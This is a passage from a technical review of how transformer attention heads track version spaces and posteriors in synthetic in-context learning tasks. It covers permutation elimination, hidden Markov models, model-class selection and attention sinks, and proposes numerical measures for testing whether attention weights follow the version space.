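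The published figure doesn't resolve the question. It plots the cosine between the query at each position and all the key vectors, but its caption doesn't identify which keys belong to inputs, used outputs or separators. The cosine also differs from the attention weight because it leaves out the lengths of the vectors and the softmax. If the plot includes keys from later in the prompt, some of them belong to feasible outputs, but the head cannot attend to them. And if the plotted prompt repeats an input, a strong match with one earlier pair would just be copying. A breakdown of the attention weights by token type would answer the question.

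A model can eliminate outputs without attending to the feasible ones. A head could instead attend equally to all the earlier labels, which are the outputs that the examples have excluded. Each label's value vector would mark its own symbol as ruled out, and a feed-forward network could then turn each mark into a large penalty on that symbol's output score. The remaining symbols would have equal scores, so the model would predict exactly the right distribution.

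### A model that attends to the excluded answers

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, found heads that work much like this. They trained a four-layer transformer on facts such as "pf = p", taken from the multiplication tables of finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a multiplication rule whose laws ensure that each row and column of its table contains every element exactly once. Each row is therefore a permutation, and an answer that has already occurred in the same row or column cannot occur there again. The researchers reassigned the symbols to elements in every prompt, so the model could not learn any fixed facts.

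Suppose the prompt contains the following facts and then asks for pe:

| Fact | Shares with the question pe | Answer ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| pf = p | Left symbol p | p |
| pp = e | Left symbol p | e |
| pn = f | Left symbol p | f |
| ee = n | Right symbol e | n |
| ae = f | Right symbol e | f |

The group's elements are a, e, f, n and p, so the answer must be a.

In the model's last layer, one head gives an average of 74.4% of its attention to answers from facts with the same left symbol as the question. Another gives 57.1% to answers from facts with the same right symbol. Both heads lower the output scores of the answers they attend to. The layer's output also raises the scores of all the symbols known to belong to the group, so the remaining candidates are the group's symbols minus the excluded answers.

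Todd and colleagues tested this account with activation patching. They identified a 16-dimensional part of the last attention layer's output that seemed to represent group membership, and copied it from one prompt into another. If the account is right, the model should combine the group members from the first prompt with the excluded answers from the second. The model's answer matched this combination 99.8% of the time. A similar test on the part that represents the excluded answers also succeeded. Both tests apply to the combined output of the layer's heads. The evidence on the two individual heads comes from their attention patterns and their direct effect on the output scores.

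The model also used elimination on quasigroup tables that it had never seen in training. Each row and column of a quasigroup's table contains every element once, but the other group laws need not hold. The model did poorly on quasigroups overall, with an accuracy of at most 50% when it couldn't copy the answer. When elimination left only one possible answer, though, the model reached about 100% accuracy with 50 facts.

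This shows that a transformer can narrow down the possible outputs of a permutation while attending more to the infeasible outputs than to the feasible ones, but it doesn't prove that the permutation model of Agarwal and colleagues works the same way.

Attention weights need not depend on the evidence. In Mohammadpour and Franke's small models, which infer a hidden cause from its effects, only one of the two attention layers contributes to the answer, and its weights depend only on position. When two tokens are available, the layer averages them roughly equally. The evidence is in the tokens' embeddings, so two effects that indicate the same cause reinforce each other in the average, while two that conflict cancel out. The attention weights are the same in both cases, although the posterior is very different.

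### Tracking a state that keeps changing

Agarwal and colleagues also studied hidden Markov models. In these, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, so it can't be identified once and for all. Each state produces the visible symbols with its own probabilities, and the model has to give the probability of each state after every symbol.

The exact method alternates between two updates, one for the symbol just seen and one for a possible change of state. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the current state persists at each step with probability 0.9. State A produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.2; otherwise they produce a 0. If both states are equally likely at first, seeing a 1 raises the probability of state A to 0.80. The state may change before the next symbol, which lowers this to 0.74. If the next symbol is a 0, the probability falls to 0.42.

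In the experiment, there were five states and five symbols. The probabilities were new in every prompt, and a header at the start encoded them. The researchers trained a nine-layer transformer on sequences of 20 symbols and tested it on longer ones. They also trained a variant with attention disabled in the top two layers. The entropy errors, in bits, were:

| Length of sequence | Full model | No attention in top two layers |
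|---|---|---|
| 20, as in training | 0.00008 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.013 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 1.79 |

Without late attention, the model was still accurate at the training length but failed on longer sequences. An error of 1.79 bits is large, since the entropy of five states is at most 2.32 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that late attention keeps the updates stable over long sequences. But it might instead help the model cope with unfamiliar positions, because both models used learned position vectors, and training on 20 symbols never adjusted the vectors for later positions. In either case, the experiment shows that attention in these layers matters, but it does not show which tokens the attention selects or whether its weights follow the posterior.

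Another architecture outperformed the transformer on this task, too. Mamba's error was 0.024 bits, and the transformer's was 0.049. The transformer's figure is far higher than in the table above, presumably because it comes from a different training run. The LSTM, which had done well on permutations, had an error of 0.416 bits, about the same as the plain feed-forward network.

### Choosing between classes of functions

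In each of these tasks, the kind of function or process is the same for every prompt. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) made the kind uncertain too. For each prompt, they chose one of two classes with equal probability, then drew a function at random from that class.

In the first experiment, the classes are rotations and permutations of the numbers 0 to 15. A rotation adds a fixed number c to every input and wraps around after 15, so there are only 16 rotations, compared with 16! permutations. Every rotation is also a permutation, so no set of examples can rule out the larger class, though examples can make it very unlikely.

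Suppose that k pairs all fit the same rotation of n numbers. A randomly chosen rotation produces these outputs with probability 1/n, because the first pair determines c and the other pairs then follow. A randomly chosen permutation produces them with probability (n − k)!/n!. Bayes' rule therefore gives

P(rotation class) = (1/n) / (1/n + (n − k)!/n!)

For example, suppose that 3 goes to 5 and 10 goes to 12. Both pairs fit c = 2. Given the first pair, a rotation must send 10 to 12, while a random permutation does so with probability 1/15. The odds are now 15 to 1 in favor of the rotation class, so its probability is 0.938. If the next input is 7, the best probability for the output 9 is slightly higher, at 0.942, because a random permutation might also send 7 to 9.

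| Pairs seen | Permutations that fit | P(rotation class) | Best probability for the rotation's next output | The same under an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.08 |

The last column shows what a model would predict if it gave equal weight to every function that fits. Equal weighting was right for the coordinate-copying task, where all hypotheses had the same prior. Here each rotation has a far higher prior than any other permutation, because only 16 rotations share half of the total probability. A model that tracked the version space perfectly could therefore still make very poor predictions if it ignored these priors.

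### Success on involutions and 3-cycles

Dalal and colleagues had the clearest success with involutions, which swap symbols in pairs. If an involution sends 3 to 9, it also sends 9 to 3. For 16 symbols, there are about two million involutions that swap every symbol with another.

Pairs with new symbols provide little evidence about whether the function is an involution. Two of them raise the probability of the involution class only from 0.50 to 0.55. Using an earlier output as an input is more informative. If 3 went to 9 and 9 then goes to 3, the probability rises to 0.95. A second success of this kind raises it to 0.996, while a single failure reduces it to zero.

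A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to weigh this evidence almost perfectly. Its entropy error was 0.011 bits, and its implied probability for the involution class was off by 0.004 on average. The results were just as good when the researchers gave the symbols new random names in every prompt. This makes sense, because checking whether 9 goes back to 3 requires only recognizing a repeated symbol.

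The second comparison was between involutions and permutations made up entirely of 3-cycles, in which a goes to b, b to c and c back to a. No function belongs to both classes. With 12 symbols, suppose that 3 goes to 9 and the next input is 9. The two classes are still equally likely. An involution must send 9 to 3, while a 3-cycle must send it to one of the ten symbols that have not yet appeared. The best prediction is therefore 1/2 for 3 and 1/20 for each of the ten others. The label for 9 then determines the class.

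The trained models had an entropy error of about 0.08 bits, with or without new names, and their class probabilities were off by about 0.001. In both experiments, the informative inputs came at regular intervals, after every two new symbols. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out a strategy based on position would require a random schedule.

They suggest that a single head could do the key step. At the second 9, it would find the earlier 9 and retrieve the 3 that came before it. An ordinary induction head works similarly but copies the token that came after. The researchers did not look for such a head in the trained model.

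Even if the head exists, its attention weights need not show the probability of the class. It could put all its weight on the earlier 9 every time, whether the involution class has a probability of 0.55 or 0.996, and leave later layers to decide how far to trust the answer. The experiments show that the model's predictions follow the posterior over classes, but they provide no evidence that any attention weight does. (Dalal and colleagues also tried the involution task on commercial language models, which were much less accurate.)

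### Failure on rotations with new names

With ordinary numbers as tokens, the small model also learned to recognize rotations, though less easily. For the first 80,000 training steps, it only tracked which outputs had been used, then quite suddenly began to identify rotations. Its final entropy error was 0.12 bits. Larger models did better, with errors of 0.008 bits at 25 million parameters and 0.005 bits at 152 million.

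The researchers then gave the numbers new random names in every prompt. A header at the start listed the names in their cyclic order, so the model still had all the information it needed. This time it failed at every size:

| Parameters | Error with ordinary numbers (bits) | Error with new names (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| 25 million | 0.008 | 1.20 |
| 152 million | 0.005 | 1.19 |
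| 316 million | Not reported | 1.17 |

The size of the error indicates what the small model was doing. A model that perfectly ruled out outputs already used but never considered rotations would average about 1.28 bits of error. For 64 symbols, the same calculation gives 2.29 bits, and the models that Dalal and colleagues trained on 64 symbols had an error of 2.30. They had learned to handle only permutations. Training a 25-million-parameter model for 500,000 steps, more than three times as long as usual, made no difference.

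The models' attention to the header seems to fit this picture. In the 25-million-parameter model, the tokens after the header gave it an average of 0.358 of their attention, close to the 0.360 they would have given it if every token had spread its attention evenly. This average is weak evidence that the model ignored the header, because it can hide a head that attends to it strongly, and one head in the first layer gave the header 0.78 of its attention. Scrambling or removing the header was a more direct test. Neither change affected the error, so the model was attending to the header without using what it contained.

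Further experiments narrow down the cause. When the researchers used the same random names in every prompt, the error fell to 0.009 bits, so unfamiliar names are not a problem if their meanings stay fixed. A model trained only to translate names into numbers using the header reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps. Models could therefore learn either to use the header or to add c, but training largely failed to combine the two skills. A model that had to do both reached only 18.6% accuracy after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

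Stable names do not make every class learnable. Functions of the form ax + b, with arithmetic that wraps around at 17, need two pairs instead of one to determine a and b. The models failed to recognize this class even with ordinary numbers, and increasing their size from 2.8 million to 25 million parameters had no effect. Dalal and colleagues suggest that the calculation has too many steps for training to find, but they leave open whether a better training method would succeed. Starting with mostly rotation prompts had made the models learn rotations about five times faster, but the researchers did not try this approach on the harder class.

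A model can sometimes learn about rotations even when its symbols change meaning in every prompt. Under this condition, the model of Todd and colleagues answered questions about cyclic groups almost perfectly. Each row in the multiplication table of a cyclic group is a rotation. But the prompts contained up to 200 facts from many rows of the table, so the model could often find the answer by elimination or by noticing which symbol leaves the others unchanged. Its accuracy was only about 60% on questions designed to require chaining facts together. The models of Dalal and colleagues saw only one row, so they could not use these shortcuts to avoid the arithmetic.

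## How do you measure whether a head follows the version space?

A head that follows the version space divides its attention weight evenly among the hypotheses that fit the examples so far and gives none to the others. Abernethy and colleagues judged whether heads did this by looking at plots of attention weights. Measuring the match numerically takes only a little more work, and a program that does so can check thousands of prompts.

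1. Choose a task in which every hypothesis has its own tokens. The coordinate-copying task qualifies, but learning a random permutation does not.
2. Generate prompts and compute the version space after each label.
3. Read the head's weights at each prediction token. The right version space for comparison is the one from the earlier labels, because the model has not yet seen the current one.
4. Add up the weights on the five coordinate tokens of the current input and report the total. Then divide each of the five weights by the total, so that they sum to 1.

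The total matters because dividing by it hides how much weight there was. A head that puts 1% of its weight on each of two surviving coordinates and the rest on earlier tokens looks the same after step 4 as a head that puts 50% on each.

Suppose a head processes the running example, in which the true coordinate is 3. After two examples, coordinates 3 and 5 survive. At the next prediction token, the head gives the five coordinates invented weights of 0.04, 0.04, 0.48, 0.04 and 0.20. These add up to 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 of the head's attention goes to earlier tokens. Dividing each weight by 0.80 gives 0.05, 0.05, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.25.

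### Four measures

The simplest measure is the total weight on the version space, which is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 for this head. This score means little without a baseline, because a head that ignored the examples and spread its weight evenly over all five coordinates would score 0.40 here, and 0.60 if three coordinates fit the examples instead of two. The score also doesn't measure how the head divides its weight among the coordinates in the version space, so a head that put all its weight on coordinate 5 would score a perfect 1 despite giving none to the other coordinate that fits.

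The distance from an even split covers this too. The target is 1/v for each of the v survivors and 0 for the rest. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights and the target, which equals the amount of weight that must move to reach the target. Here it is 0.25. Coordinate 5 has 0.25 too little, and the missing weight is on ruled-out coordinates (0.15) and coordinate 3 (0.10). The sum of the squared differences is 0.08, which is the extra squared error that these weights cause.

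The third measure compares the entropy of the weights, −Σ wⱼ log₂ wⱼ, with log₂ v, the entropy of an even split over the version space. This head's weights have an entropy of 1.59 bits, and the even split has 1 bit.

The last measure is the delay between the example that makes the true coordinate identifiable and the point at which the head's weight on it reaches some threshold, such as 0.9, and stays there. This requires weights from several prediction tokens:

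| Examples seen | Version space | Weights on coordinates 1 to 5 | Weight on version space | Distance from even split | Entropy (bits) | log₂ v (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {3, 4, 5} | 0.05, 0.05, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 2 | {3, 5} | 0.05, 0.05, 0.60, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.59 | 1 |
| 3 | {3} | 0.05, 0.05, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.46 | 0 |
| 4 | {3} | 0.01, 0.01, 0.95, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0 |

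Three examples identify the true coordinate, but the head's weight on it passes 0.9 only after the fourth, so the delay is one example. With a threshold of 0.65 there would be no delay, so any report of a delay needs to include the threshold used. In some prompts, the examples never identify the true coordinate, so there is no delay to measure.

The weight of 0.60 on coordinate 3 after two examples is an error, even though it may look like early progress towards the right answer. At that point, nothing in the prompt favors coordinate 3 over coordinate 5.

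Entropy is the easiest of these measures to misread. It ignores which tokens receive the weight, so an even split over coordinates 1 and 2 would also have an entropy of 1 bit. Two errors can also cancel, since leaked weight raises the entropy and an uneven split lowers it. Weights of 0.77 on coordinate 3 and 0.115 on each of coordinates 4 and 5 have an entropy of 1.01 bits, almost the same as the correct even split, even though their distance from that split is 0.385.

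Some papers divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens, so it runs from 0 for a single token to 1 for uniform attention. They include *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which studies how language models combine evidence from a series of letters, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which studies training language models to reason. This scale is misleading for version spaces because the number of visible tokens grows along the prompt, so the same even split over two coordinates would score 0.29 at the second prediction token and 0.21 at the fifth. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also defines an entropy for a subset of positions, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1. Applying this definition to the five coordinate tokens gives the entropies in the table.

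### Why averaged weights mislead

When all the prompts share a true coordinate, as in the averaged plots of Abernethy and colleagues, the average peaks at that coordinate long before the head has singled it out in most prompts. This happens because the true coordinate is in every prompt's version space, while each wrong coordinate is in only some of them.

We can calculate the height of the peak for a head that always splits its weight evenly over the version space. With inputs of +1 and −1, each wrong coordinate survives i examples with probability p = 2⁻ⁱ. If b of the four wrong coordinates survive, the true one gets a weight of 1/(b + 1). Its mean weight is therefore

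Σ C(4, b) pᵇ (1 − p)⁴⁻ᵇ / (b + 1)

where b runs from 0 to 4 and C(4, b) is the number of ways to choose b coordinates out of four. Because C(4, b)/(b + 1) = C(5, b + 1)/5, each term equals 1/(5p) times the probability of b + 1 successes in five trials, each with probability p. The sum covers every outcome except no successes at all, so

mean weight on the true coordinate = (1 − (1 − p)⁵) / (5p)

| Examples seen | Mean weight on the true coordinate | Mean weight on each wrong one | Prompts in which the truth is identifiable |
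|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 77% |

After one example, the true coordinate's average weight is already 2.5 times that of any other coordinate, but the head has singled it out in only one of every 16 prompts.

A head that put all its weight on one randomly chosen survivor would have the same average weights as a head that split its weight evenly among the survivors, but its weights would vary more between prompts. After one example, the weight on the true coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.19 for the even split and 0.49 for the random choice.

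Averaging causes the same problem for entropy. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages the weights over a batch of sequences before computing a head's entropy. This suits the paper's task, where each output bit depends on the same three input bits in every sequence. But in the coordinate-copying task, the version space changes from prompt to prompt. For a head that splits its weight evenly among the survivors, the averaged weights after one example have an entropy of 2.19 bits, while the average entropy within a prompt is 1.49 bits. For the head that chooses one survivor at random, the figures are 2.19 and 0. It is therefore safest to compute every measure separately for each prompt and then average the results.

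### Checking attention against the loss

The lowest possible squared error with v survivors is 1 − 1/v, averaged over random inputs. In the same situation, an even split gives the true coordinate a weight of 1/v. Averaging both over prompts gives

best possible loss = 1 − mean weight on the true coordinate

You can add a model's loss curve to its averaged attention plot. The sum is 1 at every prediction if the model splits its attention weight evenly over the version space and outputs the average it copies.

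A more general formula covers weights that are not an even split. Let t be the true coordinate, and suppose that the model outputs the weighted average of the current entries. The error is then (1 − wₜ)xₜ minus the sum of wⱼxⱼ over the other coordinates. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights don't depend on them, the expected squared error is

(1 − wₜ)² + Σ wⱼ² over j ≠ t = 1 − 2wₜ + Σ wⱼ² over all j

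The formula gives the following values for four kinds of head:

| What the head does | Mean weight on the truth after 1 and 4 examples | Loss after 1 and 4 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Splits evenly over the version space | 0.39, 0.88 | 0.61, 0.12 |
| Chooses one survivor at random | 0.39, 0.88 | 1.23, 0.23 |
| Splits evenly over the coordinates that match the latest label | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.61, 0.61 |
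| Splits evenly over all five coordinates | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.80 |

Choosing one survivor doubles the loss without changing the averaged attention, so their sum exceeds 1. The last two heads pass the sum test without following the version space, because they split their attention evenly over some other set that includes the true coordinate. The loss and the averaged attention must therefore also each match their expected values as the examples accumulate.

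This check works only if each of the five coordinates is the true one equally often in the test prompts. In the invented example, the weights after two examples give an expected loss of 0.23 if the true coordinate is 3 and 0.93 if it is 5. The average, 0.58, is above the minimum of 0.50. But a researcher who tested only prompts where the true coordinate is 3 would see a loss of 0.23 and might conclude that the model did better than the optimum.

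The formula also uses a real model's measured weights to predict its loss on each prompt. If the actual loss is clearly lower than predicted, either the rest of the network must be correcting what the head copies or the answer comes from somewhere else.

### Choosing prompts and changing labels

Sorting the prompts by version space instead of true coordinate helps distinguish a head that follows the version space from one that attends more to recent tokens or uses only the latest label. In the running example, a head that used only the latest label would give coordinate 2 as much weight as coordinates 3 and 5 after the second example. The invented head gives it only 0.05, the same as coordinates 1 and 4, which suggests that it uses both labels.

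Each group needs enough prompts. After two examples, a random sample of 1,000 prompts contains about 42 for each pair of surviving coordinates and about 21 for each set of three. A small model could also process every possible prompt. There are 32 possible inputs of +1 and −1, so there are 32³ = 32,768 ways to choose two examples and a new input. Any of the five coordinates can be the true one, which brings the total to 163,840.

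Changing the labels while keeping the inputs fixed tests whether the weights depend on the evidence. In the running example, the labels are −1, 1 and 1, and the version spaces after each example are {3, 4, 5}, {3, 5} and {3}. Shuffling the labels to 1, −1 and 1 changes the version spaces to {1, 2}, {1} and {1}. A head that follows the version space should therefore move its weight from coordinate 3 to coordinate 1.

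Shuffled labels don't always leave a coordinate that fits. With random labels, three examples rule out all five coordinates about half the time. The target is then undefined, and the prompt is of a kind that didn't appear in training. A cleaner test takes the labels from a different coordinate of the same inputs, which guarantees that at least one coordinate fits. In this example, the shuffled labels happen to be the entries of coordinate 1, so that coordinate fits.

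### Comparing heads and training runs

Several heads may follow the version space jointly. If one head puts all its weight on coordinate 3 and another on coordinate 5, together they can copy the same average as a single head that splits its weight evenly between the two. Baherwani and colleagues found this kind of sharing in a one-layer model with eight heads, where two heads jointly learned which input bits determined one of the output bits. The measures should therefore be applied both to each head separately and to the heads of a layer combined, with each head's weights scaled by how strongly it writes to the residual stream.

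*Counting on Thinking* notes that heads specialize, so averaging over all of them mixes attention to the evidence with attention that has other purposes. Choosing the best head introduces a different bias, because in a model with dozens of heads, one may match the version space fairly well by chance. *Counting on Thinking* avoids this by choosing heads on one part of the data and measuring them on another.

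The result may also depend on the random starting weights. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, all ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never learned it. The successful runs learned it at different times, and the relevant attention patterns appeared abruptly. So if one trained model lacks an even split, another run of the same model might have one, and vice versa.

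### Weight on uninformative tokens

In the invented example, 20% of the weight went to tokens outside the current input. Some of this may be on an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little information. In language models, the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in several widely used models.

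A common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this for a simple task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. Any one-layer softmax model that does this with almost no error must put almost all its weight on the start token whenever there is no trigger. In deeper models, at least one layer must do so at some position. Trained models behaved as predicted. Models with ReLU attention instead of softmax solved the task without a sink. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1.

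A head in the coordinate-copying task could use a sink for a similar reason. Before the third label of the running example, the surviving entries are 1 and −1, so the best guess is 0. The head can output 0 by splitting its weight evenly between the two or by putting all of it on a token whose value vector is zero. If it uses the zero-value token, step 4 of the procedure would magnify any tiny weights left on the coordinates, so the total weight on the coordinate tokens needs to be reported, preferably for each version space size.

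The prompts of Abernethy and colleagues have no start token, so token 0 is coordinate 1 of the first input. At the first prediction token, attention to token 0 as a sink would look like a preference for coordinate 1. This problem disappears later in the prompt, when token 0 is no longer part of the current input. Researchers can avoid it by leaving out the first prediction or training the model with a separate start token.

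Su and colleagues describe a rule that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all positions exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. In a short prompt of 30 tokens, the average total is 1 and no token can receive more than 30, so no token can reach that threshold. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests looking for tokens that have both a high attention weight and a short value vector, which works at any prompt length.

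Dividing by the total attention on the coordinates is reasonable if the sink adds nothing to the head's output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that sinks mostly store spare attention without adding to the output, even in small models, and *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that the start token's value vector shrinks during training as its attention weight grows. But *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sinks can point in the opposite direction to those of meaningful tokens, cancelling small amounts of attention to them. You can check for this by multiplying the sink's attention weight by its value vector and comparing the result with the head's total output.

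An attention sink shrinks a head's output even if the sink's value is zero. A head that puts 80% of its weight on the coordinates and the rest on the sink outputs 0.8 times the coordinates' weighted average. Later layers can correct this by multiplying by 1.25, but only if the percentage is about the same in every prompt. If they don't rescale, the loss formula still holds with the original weights instead of the rescaled ones.

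### A test with richer hypotheses

The coordinate-copying task has only five simple hypotheses. Lin and colleagues designed a task that allows any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of a small set of inputs, and still gives every hypothesis its own tokens. Each prompt begins with a table of the allowed functions. Each row lists one function's label for every input, followed by a letter that names the function. The letters change at random between prompts, so the model can't memorize which letter goes with which function.

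Lin (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Synthetic and Controllable Datasets*, gives an example with three inputs and three functions:

| Letter | Label of x₁ | Label of x₂ | Label of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the first example labels x₁ as 1, functions B and C remain. If the next example labels x₂ as 0, only C remains. In label prediction, the model can use the table as well as the earlier examples. In hypothesis identification, it must output the letter C when a query token follows the last example.

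To test hypothesis identification, Lin and colleagues use an optimal teaching set, the smallest set of examples that fits only one function in the table. For function C, the single example that labels x₂ as 0 is enough. They repeat examples from this set until the prompt has five, in random order. The true function becomes identifiable once every example in the set has appeared, which always happens by the end of the prompt, so these prompts are convenient for measuring delay. Even splits are easier to study on the label-prediction prompts, whose examples are random and often fit several functions.

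In the main experiments, each table had eight functions of five inputs. The researchers kept 16 of the 32 possible functions out of training. The other 16 can form 12,870 tables of eight, of which 12,358 were available for training and 512 for testing. Over four runs, transformers identified the function with nearly 100% accuracy on new tables of familiar functions, and with 80% to 90% accuracy on tables of only new functions. Mamba did about as well, but LSTMs and GRUs, another type of recurrent network, did no better than guessing one of eight letters. Transformers trained on tables of seven to nine functions also handled new tables of two to twelve familiar functions almost perfectly, so a researcher could vary the initial size of the version space without retraining.

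A smaller experiment, with four inputs and tables of four functions, shows that the models make good use of the table. After three examples, their accuracy on the next label was about 0.95 with the table and 0.8 without it. Both figures are close to the optimum. Without the table, all 16 functions are possible, so the model can know the label only if the same input has already appeared, which happens 58% of the time. Guessing in the remaining cases gives an accuracy of 0.79. With the table, choosing the label that most surviving functions agree on gives about 0.93. (The reported figures are approximate, which would explain why one is slightly higher than the optimum.)

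With six inputs, increasing the number of training functions from 8 to 32 also raised accuracy on new functions from 0.80 to about 0.99 late in the prompt. Without the table, the same increase raised it only to 0.90. Models trained on few functions may rely on what they memorized in training instead of using the table, so a model trained on many functions is better for studying attention to the table's rows.

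Neither the paper nor Lin's dissertation examines attention weights, and both leave the mechanism to future work. The four measures would still apply, but each function now has a whole row of tokens, so a researcher would need to sum the weights by row before comparing them with the version space. The sum should include the row's letter, because it comes after the labels and can therefore hold a summary of them. The separators between entries may also hold such summaries. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that punctuation in language models can attract spare attention but often also collects information from the tokens before it, so a researcher should check what the separators contain before discarding their weight as a sink.

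## What does such an attention pattern prove about the computation?

An even split over the version space could be the step at which a model handles its uncertainty, or a by-product of a decision that earlier layers have already made. The attention map looks the same in both cases. People can make three different claims on the strength of such a map, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far for the coordinate-copying model |
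|---|---|---|
| The weights match the version space | Measurements on many prompts with different version spaces | One prompt, plus averaged plots |
| The prediction depends on the weights | Experiments that change the weights and nothing else | None |
| The model represents its uncertainty in these weights and nowhere else | Experiments that rule out every other route from the examples to the prediction | None |

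Abernethy and colleagues report losses and attention maps, but no experiment that changes anything inside the model. A model's attention doesn't always show what determines its predictions. Their Gaussian-trained model attended to the right coordinate on inputs of +1 and −1 but predicted badly, and the models of Dalal and colleagues attended to a header whose contents had no effect on the models' error.

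The claim that the uncertainty is "nowhere else" can't be literally true of any transformer. A head computes its attention weights from the residual stream, so any information they contain about the version space must already be in the vectors that enter the layer. The weaker claim that the version space affects the prediction only through this head's weights could be true.

### Different weights can give the same prediction

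Take the running example after its first label, when coordinates 3, 4 and 5 survive, and suppose that the next input is (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1). The surviving entries are 1, 1 and −1, so the best guess is 1/3. An even split produces this guess, but so do many other sets of weights:

| Weights on coordinates 1 to 5 | Weight on other tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0, 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
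| 1/3, 2/3, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0, 1/3, 0, 0 | 2/3, on a token with a value of zero | 1/3 |

The output is the total weight on entries of 1 minus the total weight on entries of −1, so moving weight between coordinates that hold the same value doesn't change the output. The second row has no weight on one of the surviving hypotheses, and the third row has all its weight on hypotheses that the first example ruled out. A model could therefore make perfect predictions on this input with weights unrelated to the version space.

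The table assumes that the head copies only the entries. If the value vectors also contained the coordinate's number, the four outputs would differ, though later layers might ignore the difference. The model could also get the entry for coordinate 5 without attention, because the prediction token is the token for that coordinate and its entry is already in the residual stream.

### Why an even split is still the natural solution

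The alternatives in the table work for one input. A head that always gave coordinates 3, 4 and 5 weights of 2/3, 0 and 1/3 would output 1 if their entries were 1, −1 and 1, while the even split would output 1/3. Over random inputs, its expected squared error would be 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the even split. To do as well as the even split every time, a head with uneven weights would have to compare the entries with one another and adjust its weights for each input.

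Training doesn't reward this extra work, whereas softmax splits the weight evenly among tied coordinates by default.

Checking whether a trained model uses this freedom takes little compute, because it only requires running the model on all 32 possible next inputs with the examples fixed. If the weights stay the same, the average loss is at its minimum, and the model outputs what the head copies, then the weights must be an even split. If the weights change with the entries, the model may be doing something more complicated.

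Another option is to give examples whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, followed by an input of five different real numbers. If coordinates 3, 4 and 5 of that input are 0.5, −1.2 and 2, the even split gives 0.43, while weights of 2/3, 0 and 1/3 give 1. The drawback is that even the mixture-trained model probably never saw both kinds of input in one prompt.

### A tie or a lack of information?

A head may spread its weight evenly because several hypotheses fit the examples equally well, or because it has no information about the hypotheses. For example, a head whose scores are all close to zero gives even weights whatever the prompt contains. Sometimes the weights are the same in both cases. If the first input is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and its label is 1, all five coordinates fit, and both kinds of head give them equal weight. All five coordinates fit one in 16 first examples.

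Changing a single label separates them. With the input (1, 1, −1, −1, −1), a label of −1 leaves coordinates 3, 4 and 5, while a label of 1 leaves coordinates 1 and 2. At the next prediction token, the weights on the five coordinates should be:

| Head | If the label was −1 | If the label was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the version space | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Has no information | 1/5 each | 1/5 each |
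| Attends to the three latest tokens | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Abernethy and colleagues plotted the prompt with a label of −1, so their plot rules out a head with no information but not one that attends to recent tokens.

### Elimination can finish before the last layer

Even if the late head's attention weights follow the version space on every prompt, the head may not help compute it. In Abernethy and colleagues' construction, the first two layers have already selected a coordinate at the label tokens, so the last head only looks up the result.

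In the variant without the argmax, the last head does more. Earlier layers collect the evidence, and the last head converts it into probabilities. The averages it receives already rank the hypotheses correctly, but in the running example, a ruled-out coordinate can still score more than two thirds as high as a surviving one after two examples.

In a third design, the late attention weights would not show which coordinates had been ruled out. Suppose earlier layers replace the entries of ruled-out coordinates with 0. After the first example, the input (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1) becomes (0, 0, 1, 1, −1). The last head could then attend equally to all five coordinates and output their average, 1/5. If it also averaged a marker that is 1 for survivors and 0 for the rest, it would get 3/5, and a feed-forward network could divide the two numbers to get 1/3. An observer who looked only at the late weights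 would conclude that the model had learned nothing from the examples, even though it tracks the version space perfectly.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

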